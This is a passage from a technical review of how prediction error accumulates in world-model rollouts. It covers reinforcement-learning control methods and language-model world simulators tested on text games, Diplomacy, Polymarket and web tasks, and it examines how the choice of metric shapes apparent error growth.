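With $\rho$ well below 1, error leveled off after a short horizon. As $\rho$ approached 1, accuracy quickly got worse, and above 1 the error grew so fast that the researchers could not plot it. The other things they varied had less effect on the shape of the error curve. More noise made predictions less accurate but did not make them diverge faster. Expanding the state from 3 numbers to 81 left the growth rate about the same, as long as the links between the numbers did not become stronger overall. Network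 depth, layer size and the amount of training data made little difference.

Error that stops growing can also be a bad sign. In the stable system, the state keeps returning towards zero, so always predicting zero gave about as little error as the neural network did. Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases error levels off only when the predictions are already useless for control. Some of the error in their artificial system was unavoidable because they redrew the effect of the actions for every run, so the model could not learn it. When they removed that effect, error fell about a hundredfold.

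They also measured true-input error at each point of a run. On simulated balancing tasks, the error fell as the run went on, because the controllers brought the robot towards its target position, where much of the training data came from. The average one-step error can therefore be low even if predictions are poor early in a run, when the robot is still unsteady and needs the most correction.

In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) found larger differences between models. They trained four types of world model on the same randomly collected runs of simple physical scenes, and on video games, robot tasks and the board game Go. Each model received ten true states and then predicted the next 90 on its own, given the actions. The table shows the mean squared error over those 90 steps for five of the tasks. Errors in different columns are not comparable.

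| Model | Spinning body | Rolling body | Circular motion | Rotating body | Atari Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 341.6 | 0.026 | 0.823 | 0.084 | 1,094.9 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.014 | 0.978 | 0.023 | 545.7 |
| Diffusion model | 2.32 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 332.8 |
| MoSim | 0.63 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 | 2,683.9 |

MoSim learns equations of motion and predicts each state only from the one before. Its error was low at first but grew exponentially with the horizon, while the error of the other three models changed much less. Li and colleagues suggest that those three gradually lose the details of the starting state and rely on general patterns in how the scene behaves. MoSim still had the lowest 90-step error on three of the four physical tasks in the table. For example, a model whose error starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% per step remains more accurate than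 one with a constant error of 0.1 for about 48 steps.

On the spinning task, error fell at longer horizons, probably because the object comes to rest and its next state becomes easy to predict. Lambert's stable systems behave similarly because the environment removes the differences between a wrong prediction and the truth. MoSim's failure on Pong, where the state changes abruptly, shows that the choice of model also matters. Li and colleagues think a model of smooth change suits physics but not such jumps.

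### Where the preference for short rollouts comes from

Many researchers keep rollouts short because of the results that Janner and colleagues reported with their bound on branched rollouts. Their algorithm, MBPO, trains a policy on many of these rollouts. On a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 steps in the simulator as a leading model-free method (one that learns without a world model) did after 3 million.

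Researchers compared rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best results came from increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps over the course of training. Keeping rollouts at one step retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, although the researchers considered the model accurate enough at that length. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

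One-step rollouts succeed partly because the agent can generate as many as it likes from real states, trying actions there that it never tried in reality. The extra data allowed Janner and colleagues to update the policy 20 to 40 times for each real step, more often than model-free methods can usually manage without becoming unstable. A learned value function estimates the rewards after the simulated step. Janner and colleagues also found little sign of model exploitation. On Hopper, returns in the model closely matched the real ones, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns.

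These results are a narrow basis for a general rule about rollout length. The comparison of lengths comes from one robot, and within each setting every rollout had the same target length wherever it started. A 200-step rollout would continue even after reaching states unlike those in the model's training data. Janner and colleagues attribute the advantage of short rollouts to compounding error, but comparing fixed lengths can't separate the effect of rollout length from the effect of reaching unfamiliar states.

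### Learning where the model is wrong

In their 2019 work on horizons that vary by state, Xiao and colleagues used a method called AdaMVE. It learns a second function that estimates the model error over the next $h$ steps:

$$E(s,a,h)=W(s,a)+\gamma\,E(s',a',h-1).$$

Here $W(s,a)$ is the distance between the predicted next state and the real one, $s'$ is the real next state and $a'$ is the next action. The equation has the same form as the one for learning the value of future rewards, with model error in place of reward, so the agent can learn $E$ from transitions it has already recorded. It then estimates the value at every horizon up to a maximum and averages the estimates, giving less weight to horizons with more expected error.

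The researchers tested AdaMVE in a grid of four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. An agent with a fixed horizon of five steps failed to learn because errors from the fourth room corrupted its value estimates. AdaMVE reduced the horizon to about zero in that room and kept it longer elsewhere, and it learned faster than an agent with no model. In another test, an agent in rooms with walls used a model trained in an open arena. The model predicted movement correctly but got collisions wrong, and the variable horizon helped again.

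These models did not change during training. When the agent learned its model during training, plain AdaMVE gave no improvement, because the model changed faster than the error estimates could adjust. AdaMVE outperformed the comparison methods only after Xiao and colleagues trained the model on the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors. In that experiment, the maximum horizon was three steps, and the best fixed horizon for the standard method was one step. This work therefore supports varying the horizon by state, but its horizons were too short to provide much evidence about long rollouts.

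### How disagreement between models signals where to stop

Most later methods use an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task from different random starting weights or different samples of the data. The models' predictions agree in situations that appear often in the training data but scatter in unfamiliar ones, where the data don't constrain them. For example, five models might predict a robot leg's speed as 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 in a familiar position, a standard deviation of 0.06. In an unfamiliar position they might predict 0.5, 3.0, 1.8, 4.2 and 2.5, a standard deviation of 1.2. A program can calculate the standard deviation at every simulated step without knowing the true state, and end the rollout when it gets too large.

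In a simple example from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of models to predict the payouts of two slot machines, using recordings in which the player used only one. The models agreed closely about that machine and disagreed about ten times as much about the other.

Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, applied this idea to MBPO. Their algorithm, MACURA, adjusts its threshold throughout training. In each round it starts many rollouts from real states and finds the level of disagreement that 95% of the first predictions stay below. It averages these levels over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a scaling factor, which the researchers tune for each task. A rollout ends when disagreement reaches the threshold. It also ends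 after ten steps, because small errors can add up even when disagreement stays below the threshold at every step.

MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robots, and the difference was largest on complex ones such as a humanoid. The stopping rule accounts for only part of this advantage. MACURA's agent also added random variation to its actions in the real environment to collect more varied data, while the MBPO agent in the main comparison did not. On the humanoid, MACURA did substantially worse without this variation.

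When the scaling factor set a loose threshold, the policy exploited the model's errors, but a very strict threshold also made learning unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the rollouts that survived the strict threshold covered too narrow a range of states, so the value estimate overfitted to them. Avoiding model error can therefore harm learning, apart from any loss of foresight.

Disagreement between the models also makes simulated runs spread out more than real ones would. The usual scheme, which Chua and colleagues introduced, picks a model at random for each step. If the models disagree, this switching adds randomness that the real environment doesn't have. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) presents Infoprop, a method designed to remove the extra randomness. Infoprop combines the models' predictions into one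 estimate of the environment, including its natural noise, and treats their disagreement as additional noise. From each sampled prediction, it infers the probable environment state without the additional noise and continues the run from that state.

The uncertainty that remains after this inference measures how much information the model's errors have destroyed. Infoprop ends a rollout when the information lost in one step, or in total since the start, is too large. The running total accounts for many small errors in a row, which MACURA handles only with its fixed cap. On common simulated tasks, Infoprop allowed substantially longer rollouts and gave the best results among comparable methods at the time.

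Its derivation assumes that the ensemble's average prediction has no systematic error, which is the main weakness of every method based on disagreement. If all the training data came from a dry floor, all the models may confidently predict that the robot will grip a wet one. Because the models agree, the rollout would continue when it should stop.

### Truncating rollouts while training the model

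In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) used the same signal earlier, while training the world model itself. Their model is trained on its errors in free-running predictions of up to 32 steps. Early in training the later steps are mostly nonsense, so the program ends each rollout when five prediction heads (separate output layers on one shared network) disagree too much. After a warm-up period, it always allows at least four steps.

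The test used recordings of a simulated four-legged robot. Errors were scaled so that always predicting the average state would score about 1. For most of their training, the comparison models used a fixed length of 32 or 8 steps.

| Practice rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Simulated steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
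| Ended by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The model with eight-step practice was the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160, so anyone testing only at 32 steps would have chosen the wrong model for long rollouts. The last column measures resource use. For the method with disagreement, it counts the steps needed to match the accuracy of 32-step practice.

Zymla and colleagues also recorded how the length of the training rollouts changed over time and replayed the same schedule on new models without using disagreement. The new models were just as accurate, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and gradually lengthening them. Disagreement was just a convenient way to find the schedule. Policies trained with the more accurate model were not clearly better, and they exploited the model unless the researchers penalised uncertain states. Without the penalty,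 predicted rewards were higher and the gap between predicted and simulated performance was wider.

### Rollouts of several hundred steps

The best evidence for long rollouts comes from work that Ni and colleagues first released in December 2025. They studied offline learning, in which an agent learns only from fixed recordings. If the agent overestimates the value of an action missing from the recordings, no real experience will correct the mistake. Most offline methods are therefore pessimistic. They subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, and they keep rollouts short.

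Ni and colleagues dropped the penalty and found that long rollouts could partly replace it. Longer rollouts accumulate more model error, but they can help because they replace more of the terminal value estimate with predicted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate keeps 90% of its weight after 10 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. This improves the result if the predicted rewards are more reliable than the value estimate, as they often are in offline learning.

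The NEUBAY algorithm trains 100 world models. For each rollout it picks one model, starts from a recorded state and continues until disagreement among the 100 models exceeds a threshold or the episode ends, with no other limit on length. The default threshold is the largest disagreement on any step in the recorded data. The policy has a memory, so during a real run it can infer which of the models the environment resembles and adapt accordingly.

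Another change keeps the predicted states from growing without limit. Each model predicts the change from one state to the next, and layer normalisation rescales the $k$ internal values from which it calculates this change to a fixed overall size, $\sqrt{k}$. If $\lVert W\rVert$ is the size of the final layer's weights, the predicted state after $H$ steps can be at most

$$H\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert$$

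away from the start. This distance grows linearly with the horizon, whereas an unrestricted model can diverge exponentially. In a test on a simulated running robot, predictions without layer normalisation began to blow up after around ten steps. The limit doesn't make a prediction correct, but it rules out the most extreme errors. In the same test, disagreement and actual error had a rank correlation of 0.80, so disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were bad.

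Rollouts were far longer than usual. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the maximum was between 256 and 1,000. The next table shows how scores changed when Ni and colleagues made the threshold stricter or the ensemble smaller. A threshold of 0.99, for example, ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds its level on 99% of recorded steps. Scores are averages, with 100 representing expert performance.

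| Tasks | Default: threshold 1.0, 100 models | Threshold 0.999 | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.9 | 20 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| Maze navigation | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

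D4RL and NeoRL are collections of recordings. The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero. At a threshold of 0.9, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets, and in these failures the agent's value estimates were far too high. This threshold is severe. By a rough calculation, even a rollout that visited exactly the same kinds of state as the recordings would have a 10% chance of ending at each step and would last about ten steps on average. Reducing the ensemble from 100 models to 5 did less damage on the walking and running tasks, so a large ensemble helps there, but long rollouts are possible without it.

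NEUBAY's results are good but not the best overall. It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, and 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL. On the full set of maze tasks it averaged 28.8, while the best model-based method reached 64.9. It had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. The researchers chose two settings per dataset by checking performance in the real environment. This is common practice, including for the competing methods, but someone with only recordings could not do it.

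NEUBAY did better when the recordings covered a wider range of situations. Among datasets of reasonable quality, it was one of the best methods on 5 of the 7 with moderate variety, but on only 3 of the 15 with little variety. On Hopper, the robot in Janner's length comparison, it scored 110.6 with varied recordings from the training of an earlier agent, higher than any other method. With recordings from a single mediocre policy, it scored 54.2, about half the best result. Adding a penalty for uncertainty raised the second score to 105.8. Across all the walking and running tasks, a small penalty changed the average score little, and a heavy one lowered it.

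Differences between the methods explain some of the apparent conflict with Janner's results. MBPO collects new real data throughout training, which helps to correct an inflated value estimate, so it loses less by relying on that estimate after a few steps. Janner's 200-step rollouts also continued regardless of uncertainty, while NEUBAY's stopped at the edge of the familiar region. Ni and colleagues show that long rollouts can be safe within that region, and that an offline agent without pessimism needs them. But methods that combine short rollouts with a well-chosen penalty still had higher averages, so the results don't show that long rollouts are better than that combination.

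### Covering more time with fewer predictions

Another approach is to have each model call cover more time. In Lambert's recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor, a model trained on data with fewer time steps per second was clearly more accurate, even though the same number of predictions covered a longer period.

Direct prediction covers the whole horizon in one call. In experiments by Asadi, Kim and colleagues, their multi-step model gave better value estimates and action choices than a one-step model applied repeatedly. But with two possible actions at each step, there are 1,024 ten-step action sequences, and most of them will never appear in the training data.

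*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) uses a compromise between these approaches. The study keeps fixed a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and trains a small network on imagined rollouts to correct the policy's actions. Each call to the world model takes five actions and predicts a compressed description of what the cameras will show afterwards. On a set of long household-style tasks in simulation, the corrections raised the success rate from 52.0% to 71.2%.

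Tang and colleagues compared imagined rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 time steps, which required 2, 5 and 10 model calls. Longer rollouts gave better policies within this range. The imagined reward is 1 if the task looks complete and 0 otherwise, and they suggest that shorter rollouts may do worse because a ten-step rollout that begins early in a task will rarely reach the end. Their training method also favors longer rollouts because it has no terminal value estimate to account for what happens after the last imagined step. The test could not go beyond 50 steps because the original policy plans only 50 actions at a time, so it doesn't show where the benefit would end.

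The same study compared two versions of the world model with the same network design, one trained only on true inputs and the other trained on its own predictions. After 100 time steps, or 20 calls, the second version's squared error in the reconstructed images was about one-ninth that of the first. Policies trained with the second version succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the first. This qualifies Lambert's finding that training choices matter little, because Lambert's experiments varied the size and type of model but trained all of them on true inputs.

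### What carries over to text

The environment should also affect how errors accumulate in text models, since events on a shared drive, for example, erase some wrong predictions and leave others in place. But a wrong fact stays fully wrong until a later event replaces it, whereas an error in predicting a swing's motion shrinks as the swing slows. Text models may therefore have no equivalent of the small, harmless errors that make long rollouts usable in control.

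A language model that loses track of the details can keep predicting a plausible confirmation page, much like Lambert's constant zero prediction. Its error may stay level over many steps for that reason alone. Comparing the model with one that ignores the agent's actions is a useful check. If the two are equally accurate at step ten, the rollout contains no information about which action to choose.

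Ensembles are harder to transfer to language models. Ni's group trained 100 small networks in about six hours on a single GPU, but training that many large language models is not feasible. Sampling one language model several times instead has the same weakness as majority voting, and the samples also vary because of wording and real uncertainty about the environment. In control, Zymla and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to produce varied predictions. At two of the three dropout rates they tried, rollouts never grew beyond the minimum length, and at the third, dropout was less accurate than the five heads. Small extra heads on a shared language model might work better, though they would still share most of their errors.

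Disagreement is also hard to measure in text, because differences in wording don't match differences in fact. A program would have to check each prediction for a specific fact, such as whether the billing job can still read its files, and compare the results. This requires knowing which facts matter before the rollout reaches the step that depends on them. Layer normalisation, which language models already use, limits the size of internal numbers but doesn't limit the number of false statements.

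The tradeoff with the terminal value estimate does apply to text, because the office agent, like Tang's robot, may get no useful signal from a short rollout.

Most of these control experiments, though, train the agent on thousands of rollouts, so an occasional bad one has little effect. By contrast, an office agent may compare only three or four rollouts before deleting a folder. NEUBAY's success with rollouts of several hundred steps is therefore not evidence that a single rollout of that length is reliable enough to justify an irreversible action.

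## Language-model rollouts checked step by step against the real environment

Researchers need an environment that reveals its true state after every action to measure how far a language model's rollout drifts. Text games, board games and market records can do this. Most studies that use them measure only how well the model predicts from true inputs, and few feed the model's predictions back to it.

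### A ten-step figure from a one-step test

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) ran the first quantitative test in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* Their dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about scientific or everyday processes. Each state is a structured list of about ten objects, on average, and their properties. GPT-4 had to predict the next state from the current state, an action and, in most versions of the test, the rules of the game.

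When the true state changed, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. Its best score was 77.1% on the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on, and 49.7% on changes the environment then makes by itself, such as a cup filling under the tap. The failure of the office agent's billing job is also an indirect effect, since deleting a folder doesn't affect the job until it runs.

Wang, Todd and colleagues calculated that accuracy would fall to $0.599^{10}$, or less than 1%, after ten steps. They did not run a ten-step rollout to measure this, and GPT-4 always received the true previous state. The calculation assumes that every action changes something and that the model never recovers from a mistake. The test sample also gave rare and common types of action similar weight, which a real game would not. But in a real rollout, GPT-4 would also have to work from flawed states, so the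 true figure could be higher or lower.

High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on transitions where the state changes. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a much smaller model on the same dataset, using reinforcement learning with prediction accuracy as the reward. The model predicted 63.2% of all transitions correctly, close to GPT-4's 64.8%. But when the state changed, it was right only 33.8% of the time, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4. (GPT-4's score here is 51.6% rather than 59.9% because it comes from a version of the test in which the model lists only the differences between states.) The small model nearly matched GPT-4 overall because it was more accurate on transitions where nothing changed, which are the least useful for lookahead.

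One-step accuracy also depends on which states the agent visits. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tracked a world model in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, while an agent learned to play. A fixed model exactly predicted 81% of observations early in the agent's training but only 68% later. If errors were independent, the chance of a perfect six-step rollout would fall from 28% to 10%. A model that kept learning alongside its own agent stayed at 84% to 86%. It also predicted about three-quarters of the steps that ended a game, compared with about half for the fixed model.

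### Diplomacy and Polymarket

The most detailed rollout measurements come from Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They studied "event worlds", where several people act, things can change while the agent does nothing, and the agent sees only a log of events.

One of their two environments is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. In each phase, all players write their orders in secret, and fixed rules then determine the next board. The researchers started from 33,279 recorded human games played without negotiation and kept the 99.7% that a rules program could reproduce exactly. Of these, the seven-player games provide 940,000 transitions.

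The other is Polymarket, where traders buy and sell shares in the outcomes of future events. A share's price, between 0 and 1, serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The data cover 4,176 markets and 79 million orders, with 1.02 million one-hour transitions. No program can determine the next price exactly, because it depends on traders' beliefs and on waiting offers that are missing from the log.

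Each model was tested under two conditions. In one, it received the orders that all players or traders went on to submit, so it had to predict only their effects. In the other, it received only the agent's own orders, which are the only ones an agent knows when planning its next move, so it also had to predict everyone else's.

The researchers prompted two of the models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, at a low reasoning setting. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 samples from each environment. In Diplomacy, none of the models received a map or a list of legal orders.

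The Diplomacy test covered five phases in each of 500 games, once with free-running prediction and once with true inputs. Exact match is the percentage of boards with no mistakes. The F1 score gives partial credit by comparing the owner, type and location of each unit with the real board, and it penalises missing and invented units. The table shows the scores at the fifth step.

| Orders supplied | Model | F1, true input | F1, free-running | Exact match, true input | Exact match, free-running |
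|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players' | GPT-6-Luna | 91.7 | 65.7 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| All players' | GPT-6-Sol | 96.4 | 83.4 | 57.2 | 0.2 |
| All players' | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.5 | 91.9 | 65.4 | 5.6 |
| All players' | Qwen3-8B | 97.9 | 94.1 | 68.8 | 13.2 |
| Agent's only | GPT-6-Luna | 85.9 | 52.8 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Agent's only | GPT-6-Sol | 86.6 | 53.9 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Agent's only | Qwen3-1.7B | 86.0 | 55.1 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
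| Agent's only | Qwen3-8B | 86.5 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 |

Both kinds of prediction use the same games and the same orders, so the difference between them measures compounding directly. When all orders were known, GPT-6-Sol lost 13 points of F1 to compounding and Qwen3-8B lost about 4, so fine-tuning reduced the accumulation of error. Some of the prompted models' losses may come from formatting, because an unreadable prediction ended the rollout and all its remaining steps scored zero. When only the agent's orders were known, every model lost more than 30 points, and fine-tuning hardly helped.

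These scores are inflated because most units stay in place in any one phase. Copying the current board unchanged earns an F1 of 81.5 on single steps, and GPT-6-Sol, given only the agent's orders, scored barely higher on the same test, at 83.3. Copying the starting board through all five phases would presumably score below 81.5, since units keep moving, but the study doesn't report that score. It is therefore unclear whether a free-running score of 53.9 is any better than predicting no change.

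At every step, the model also received all players' orders from the real game, whereas in a real lookahead it would have to guess the other players' orders too. Each order names a unit and its location, so the model could find out where many units really were even if they were missing or misplaced on its own predicted board.

The formula $(1-e)^H$ gives only a rough check on these results, because phases differ in difficulty. If Qwen3-8B had been right 68.8% of the time at each of five independent steps, 15% of its final boards would have been perfect, close to the measured 13.2%. For GPT-6-Sol the formula gives 6%, but the measured figure was 0.2%. GPT-6-Sol therefore seems to have made errors much more often when predicting from its own flawed boards than from real ones.

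### When the uncertainty comes from other people

More training data nearly solved the part of the problem that depends on the rules. After training on 320,000 transitions, Qwen3-8B predicted the next board exactly in 93.8% of cases when given all the orders, and in 24.4% when given only the agent's orders.

A further comparison shows that poor knowledge of the rules does not explain the low second score. Ni, Liu and colleagues used DipNet, a network trained to imitate human players, to guess the other players' orders, and then gave those guesses to the rules program. Although the program applies the rules perfectly, this combination got only 24.7% of boards right. DipNet guessed 46% of individual orders correctly, and one wrong guess can make the whole predicted board wrong.

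Giving the models a longer history of the game helped little. Adding negotiation messages, tested on a separate set of games, didn't help much either. Asking GPT-6-Sol to predict the other players' orders before predicting the board raised its exact-match rate from 7.5% to 11.9%, still far below the 40.5% it reached when given all the orders.

Even a perfect model of the game would therefore make some errors in the second condition, because players in the same position can reasonably choose different orders, and the test compares one predicted board with the one that happened. This matters for the office agent when colleagues are using the same drive. If the agent works alone, the condition with all orders known is the closer comparison.

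### Hour-by-hour forecasts and direct forecasts

In Polymarket, the researchers compared a 24-step rollout, one step per hour, with a direct forecast of the price 24 hours ahead. They scored whether the model correctly predicted a rise, a fall or no change. The fine-tuned models were more accurate with direct forecasts, both when given all orders and when given only the agent's orders. With all orders, Qwen3-1.7B was right 64.4% of the time by direct forecast and 60.2% by rollout, and Qwen3-8B was right 63.8% and 61.2% of the time. The rollouts were less accurate even though they received real information about trading activity after every hour, which the direct forecasts did not.

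GPT-6-Luna, by contrast, scored higher by rollout (57.4%) than by direct forecast (35.6%), mainly because it directly forecast "no change" in 45.4% of cases, while the price stayed the same in only 3.6%. The rollout scoring hid this bias because it counted an answer as "no change" only if the 24 hourly probabilities of no change multiplied to at least 0.5. Those probabilities would have to average about 97% to reach that threshold. GPT-6-Luna's result is therefore poor evidence that predicting in small steps improves accuracy.

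None of the models predicted prices well. Always predicting a fall would have been right 49.4% of the time. On average, neither method came closer to the real price than assuming no change, which was off by 0.99 cents. The best model was off by 1.02 cents.

The prompted models overstated the chance that the price would stay the same, and the gap widened as the horizon grew. The researchers compared predictions for 5 minutes, 1 hour and 24 hours ahead with how often the price really stayed the same. A version of Qwen3-1.7B whose training data included all three horizons matched the real frequency at each one. An agent that looks ahead using a model with this bias would tend to underestimate delayed effects, including delayed harm.

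### Predictions for actions that nobody took

With the rules program for Diplomacy, researchers can check a model's predictions for actions other than the recorded one. Ni, Liu and colleagues took 504 movement phases and replaced one player's orders with alternatives, such as random legal orders or orders for every unit to hold. They kept the other players' orders as recorded and calculated the true result.

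Some replacements made no difference to the next board, for example because another unit would have blocked the move anyway. The table shows how often the models predicted a difference in these cases.

| Model | Agent's orders only | All players' orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 45.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.6% | 29.4% |

A model given only the agent's orders has to predict what the other players do, and its predictions may differ for each alternative action by the agent. The estimated effect of the agent's action then includes the effects of those differences. Supplying the other players' real orders removed much of this error for the fine-tuned models.

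The GPT-6 models got worse instead, partly because they gave different answers to the same prompt. Of the 17 prompts submitted more than once at temperature zero, GPT-6-Sol answered only three consistently and GPT-6-Luna two, while the fine-tuned models answered all 17 consistently. If an agent simulates each action only once with an inconsistent model, this variation alone could lead it to prefer one of two equally good actions or reject the better one.

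The opposite problem appeared in Polymarket. The researchers reversed the agent's orders, turning purchases into sales, and checked whether the predicted price moved in the expected direction. GPT-6-Luna's prediction did so 93.6% of the time and GPT-6-Sol's 84.1%. The fine-tuned models' predictions did so only about 52% of the time, and often showed almost no response. Their forecasts were more accurate overall, but took less account of what the agent did. This evidence is weaker than the Diplomacy result because the expected direction comes from average price movements in the log, and traders may buy because of news that would have raised the price anyway.

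### Web pages, software and text games

Tests of world models for websites and software mostly give the model true inputs at each step, even when the tasks are long. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on more than a million web interactions and says it can simulate more than 30 steps. Its test of long-horizon consistency uses recorded sessions of more than ten steps, but gives the model the full interaction history before it predicts the next page. The largest version scored 77.0 out of 100 for factual accuracy on this test, compared with an average of 71.0 across all nine tests. A long history therefore did not seem to reduce accuracy, but the test doesn't measure how accurate the model would be after ten of its own predictions.

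*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends this kind of prediction to seven areas, including command lines, phone apps and software development. Its model also predicts the next observation from the interaction history, and the benchmark uses both a language-model judge and rule-based checks. One-step results for prompted models vary widely between environments. According to *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 73.1% in SciWorld with three examples, while prompted models levelled off in the mid-50s on a simulated shopping site.

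Studies of web agents provide some indirect evidence about longer horizons. Gu and colleagues found that at short horizons, short descriptions of what changed on a page were about as useful for choosing actions as full page descriptions. But Li and colleagues note in their survey that this format got worse fastest as the planning horizon grew. A description of changes leaves out everything that stayed the same, so later predictions may be missing necessary facts.

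*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how the accuracy of free-running text predictions changes with rollout length. It tests world models in seven text environments, including mazes, household tasks, online shopping and Wordle. Each model starts from a real observation and then works from its own predictions for up to five steps, with actions taken from recorded sessions. The score is token F1, which measures how many words the predicted and real texts share. A score of 1 means they use the same words.

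| World model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| PatchWorld-Residual | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| PatchWorld-Simple | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The two PatchWorld systems are Python programs that a language model wrote from recorded interactions. The Residual version also contains a table of exact phrases from its training data. The paper's figure for PatchWorld-Simple at step five is 0.31 in the table but 0.40 in the text.

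The prompted language model lost 8% of its score between the first step and the fifth. In Diplomacy, GPT-6-Sol's exact match fell from 57.2% to 0.2% over the same steps. The two results come from different environments and use different metrics, and the choice of metric alone can make the same rollout seem stable or useless.

### How the metric changes the apparent rate of decay

Exact match makes decay look fast because a prediction with one mistake scores the same as a prediction with many. If a Diplomacy board has 30 units and a model gets each one right independently with a probability of 96.4%, it gets the whole board right 33% of the time. If its accuracy per unit falls to 83.4%, it gets the whole board right only 0.4% of the time.

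Measured by F1, the same Diplomacy rollouts show no sign of exponential growth in error. With all orders known, GPT-6-Sol fell 3.6 points short of a perfect score with true input and 16.6 points short after five free-running steps. If each step added 3.6 points, the shortfall after five steps would be 18 points. None of the eight results in the Diplomacy table shows more than a fivefold increase in the shortfall.

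Accuracy can also appear to decay even when errors don't compound. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, trained small networks to predict the text that follows each move in a maze. The networks received the true earlier observations throughout, so their wording errors could not affect later predictions. If such a network got 98% of individual observations exactly right, independently of one another, it would still get only $0.98^8$, or 85%, of eight-step sequences completely right. To isolate compounding, a test has to compare free-running and true-input prediction at the same step, as the Diplomacy study does.

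Exact match gives a near miss the same score as nonsense. *Mind-Studio* (2026) found that a language model predicting several frames ahead in Atari games scored close to zero when objects moved a lot. A score of zero could mean that every object was one pixel out of place or that the predicted positions were completely wrong.

Text overlap has the opposite weakness, in that it can give a high score to a prediction that gets the most important fact wrong. If the office agent's model predicts "billing job finished, 212 invoices sent" and the real message is "billing job failed, 0 invoices sent", four of the six words match and the token F1 is 0.67. That is higher than the prompted language model's average at any step in the PatchWorld test, even though no invoices were sent.

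Text environments often reuse the same phrases, so a model can keep scoring well on overlap long after it has lost track of the state. Bai and colleagues also found that better overlap did not lead to better decisions. A fine-tuned language model had the highest one-step score, 0.85, but agents that used it to look one step ahead completed 63.5% of their tasks, compared with 74.4% for agents without lookahead. Agents that looked ahead with PatchWorld-Simple, whose overlap fell fastest in the rollouts, completed 76.4%. Because these agents looked only one step ahead, the result doesn't show which model would be best over five steps.

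Many web studies use a language model as a judge to allow for differences in wording. Xiao, Tu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate whether a predicted page showed the correct effect of the action. In a separate comparison, it picked the more realistic of the predicted and real pages. The two measures can differ widely. When models described the result of an action in words, the judge picked Claude Opus 4.1's version as more realistic than the real one in 63% of comparisons, but gave it only 29.4 out of 100 for factual accuracy. Scores also depend on which model is the judge, as the smallest WebWorld model scored 42.2 for realism with GPT-4o and 31.7 with Claude Opus 4.1.

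Realism scores could therefore stay level throughout a rollout that has gone wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that a prompted model can invent a false result and then remain consistent with it. It reports 97% success inside one such simulation but 3% when the same actions were replayed in the real environment. WebWorld also tends to predict that the agent's actions will succeed. A judge that checks only whether a page is believable could still give a high score to a convincing confirmation of an order that failed.

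Some metrics avoid crediting unchanged text. Wu and colleagues scored only the items that changed on a web page, and reinforcement learning raised their model's F1 on these from 49.9% to 65.1%. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) scores predictions by how well they match the correct next state. Its model reached 80.8% on this measure, compared with 70.2% for WebWorld's smallest model, and used less than a quarter as many tokens. Its predictions were also more useful for ranking actions in a separate test.

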